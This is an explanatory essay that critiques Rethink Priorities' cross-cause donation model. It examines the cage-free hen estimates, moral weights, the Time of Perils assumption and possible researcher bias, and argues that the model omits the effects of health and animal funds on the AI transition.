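Some criticisms concern figures that anyone can check. Under Rethink Priorities' post about the first round, a reader asked how the organization had estimated the number of hens that cage-free campaigns help. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, said she had combined two sources. Animal Charity Evaluators gave a best guess of 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League, which runs such campaigns, reported 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied that second figure by 6 to 15 because campaigns also make changes happen sooner, then cut the result by 70% because extra money probably achieves less than past money did. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar.

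The reader objected that the Animal Charity Evaluators figure also describes past spending and so needs a cut too, which seems right. But even the same 70% cut would only reduce the combined estimate to about 5, and the reader thought a smaller cut would be enough. Moral weights can matter far more. The lowest quiz option that counts animals at all values a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's, but the reader thought a value a thousand times lower, one millionth, was also reasonable based on numbers of neurons.

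Duffy said that the estimates for catastrophic-risk funds largely adopt a bigger assumption, the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which Thorstad doubts. Without the lasting fall in extinction risk that it predicts, the 10³¹ scores would be much smaller. Duffy considers this reliance a weakness and hopes to add other possibilities. At launch, five of the fund's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, excluded everything more than a century away, which limits the effect on the fund if the assumption is wrong.

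Another reader worried about the researchers' own interests. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank these, and concluded that half the researchers had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none had a special interest in global health. Davis answered that these were not the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He accepted that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, but asked critics to say which inputs were wrong. The reader still thought the team's make-up mattered, because the model relies on so many subjective judgments. Rethink Priorities also discloses grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, all of which run funds that the model supports. It says it has no direct role in their grant decisions.

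Publishing the inputs is a good way to address suspicions that someone chose a convenient number. It helps less with effects the team left out, because readers have no number to dispute.

### The missing term

The model leaves out the effect that Hinchcliffe's argument is about. Rethink Priorities confirms that it doesn't yet count flow-through effects, and plans to give priority to adding them later in 2026. In the March data, GiveWell's lives-saved effect is zero for every period after the first century, so even a donor who gives the far future full weight gets no long-run benefit from the lives that nets save. With both effects included, a fund's value would be roughly

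D × (share that survives the risk of extinction) × (AI multiplier) + w × Δp × S

The model estimates the first part. The second part, the fund's own effect on the AI transition, is missing for health and animal funds.

Adding it would require an estimate of Δp for every fund, and with stakes this large, even a tiny effect would dominate the score. GiveWell's risk-neutral score would double if its grants did about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ as much good through AI as the AI fund does. If they did a billionth as much, their effect on AI would be worth about 10²¹, and everything GiveWell knows about malaria would be irrelevant to its score. Davis wants to include secondary effects eventually, but without letting very uncertain ones dominate every comparison or favouring causes that have more data.

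The problem would remain even if GiveWell's grants were equally likely to help or harm the AI transition by the same amount. The two possibilities would cancel out for a risk-neutral donor, but the sceptical scoring gives less weight to the best results and full weight to the worst, so the average would be about −2% of the size of the effect. If the effect were worth 10²¹ in either direction, GiveWell's score would fall from 19,796 to about −2 × 10¹⁹. Donors who use this scoring because they distrust speculative benefits would then have to reject malaria nets over a harm that is just as uncertain.

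The model would also need a way to count better futures as well as longer ones. It scores catastrophic-risk funds by the years of human life they save, so a hen campaign that made AI systems kinder to animals or digital minds would get no credit unless it also prevented deaths. Counting that benefit would require a new unit and a moral weight for digital minds. The model would also have to account separately for when a campaign influences AI, because its existing factors depend on when the benefit occurs. A campaign might have to influence AI by 2030 to produce a benefit in 2600.

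The nuclear and pandemic funds might be a sensible place to start. Davis already expects them to need their own AI discounts, since a pandemic is one way AI could cause a disaster. Their effects on the AI transition are also easier to trace than those of bed nets or hen campaigns. The model would still have to avoid counting the same prevented pandemic twice.
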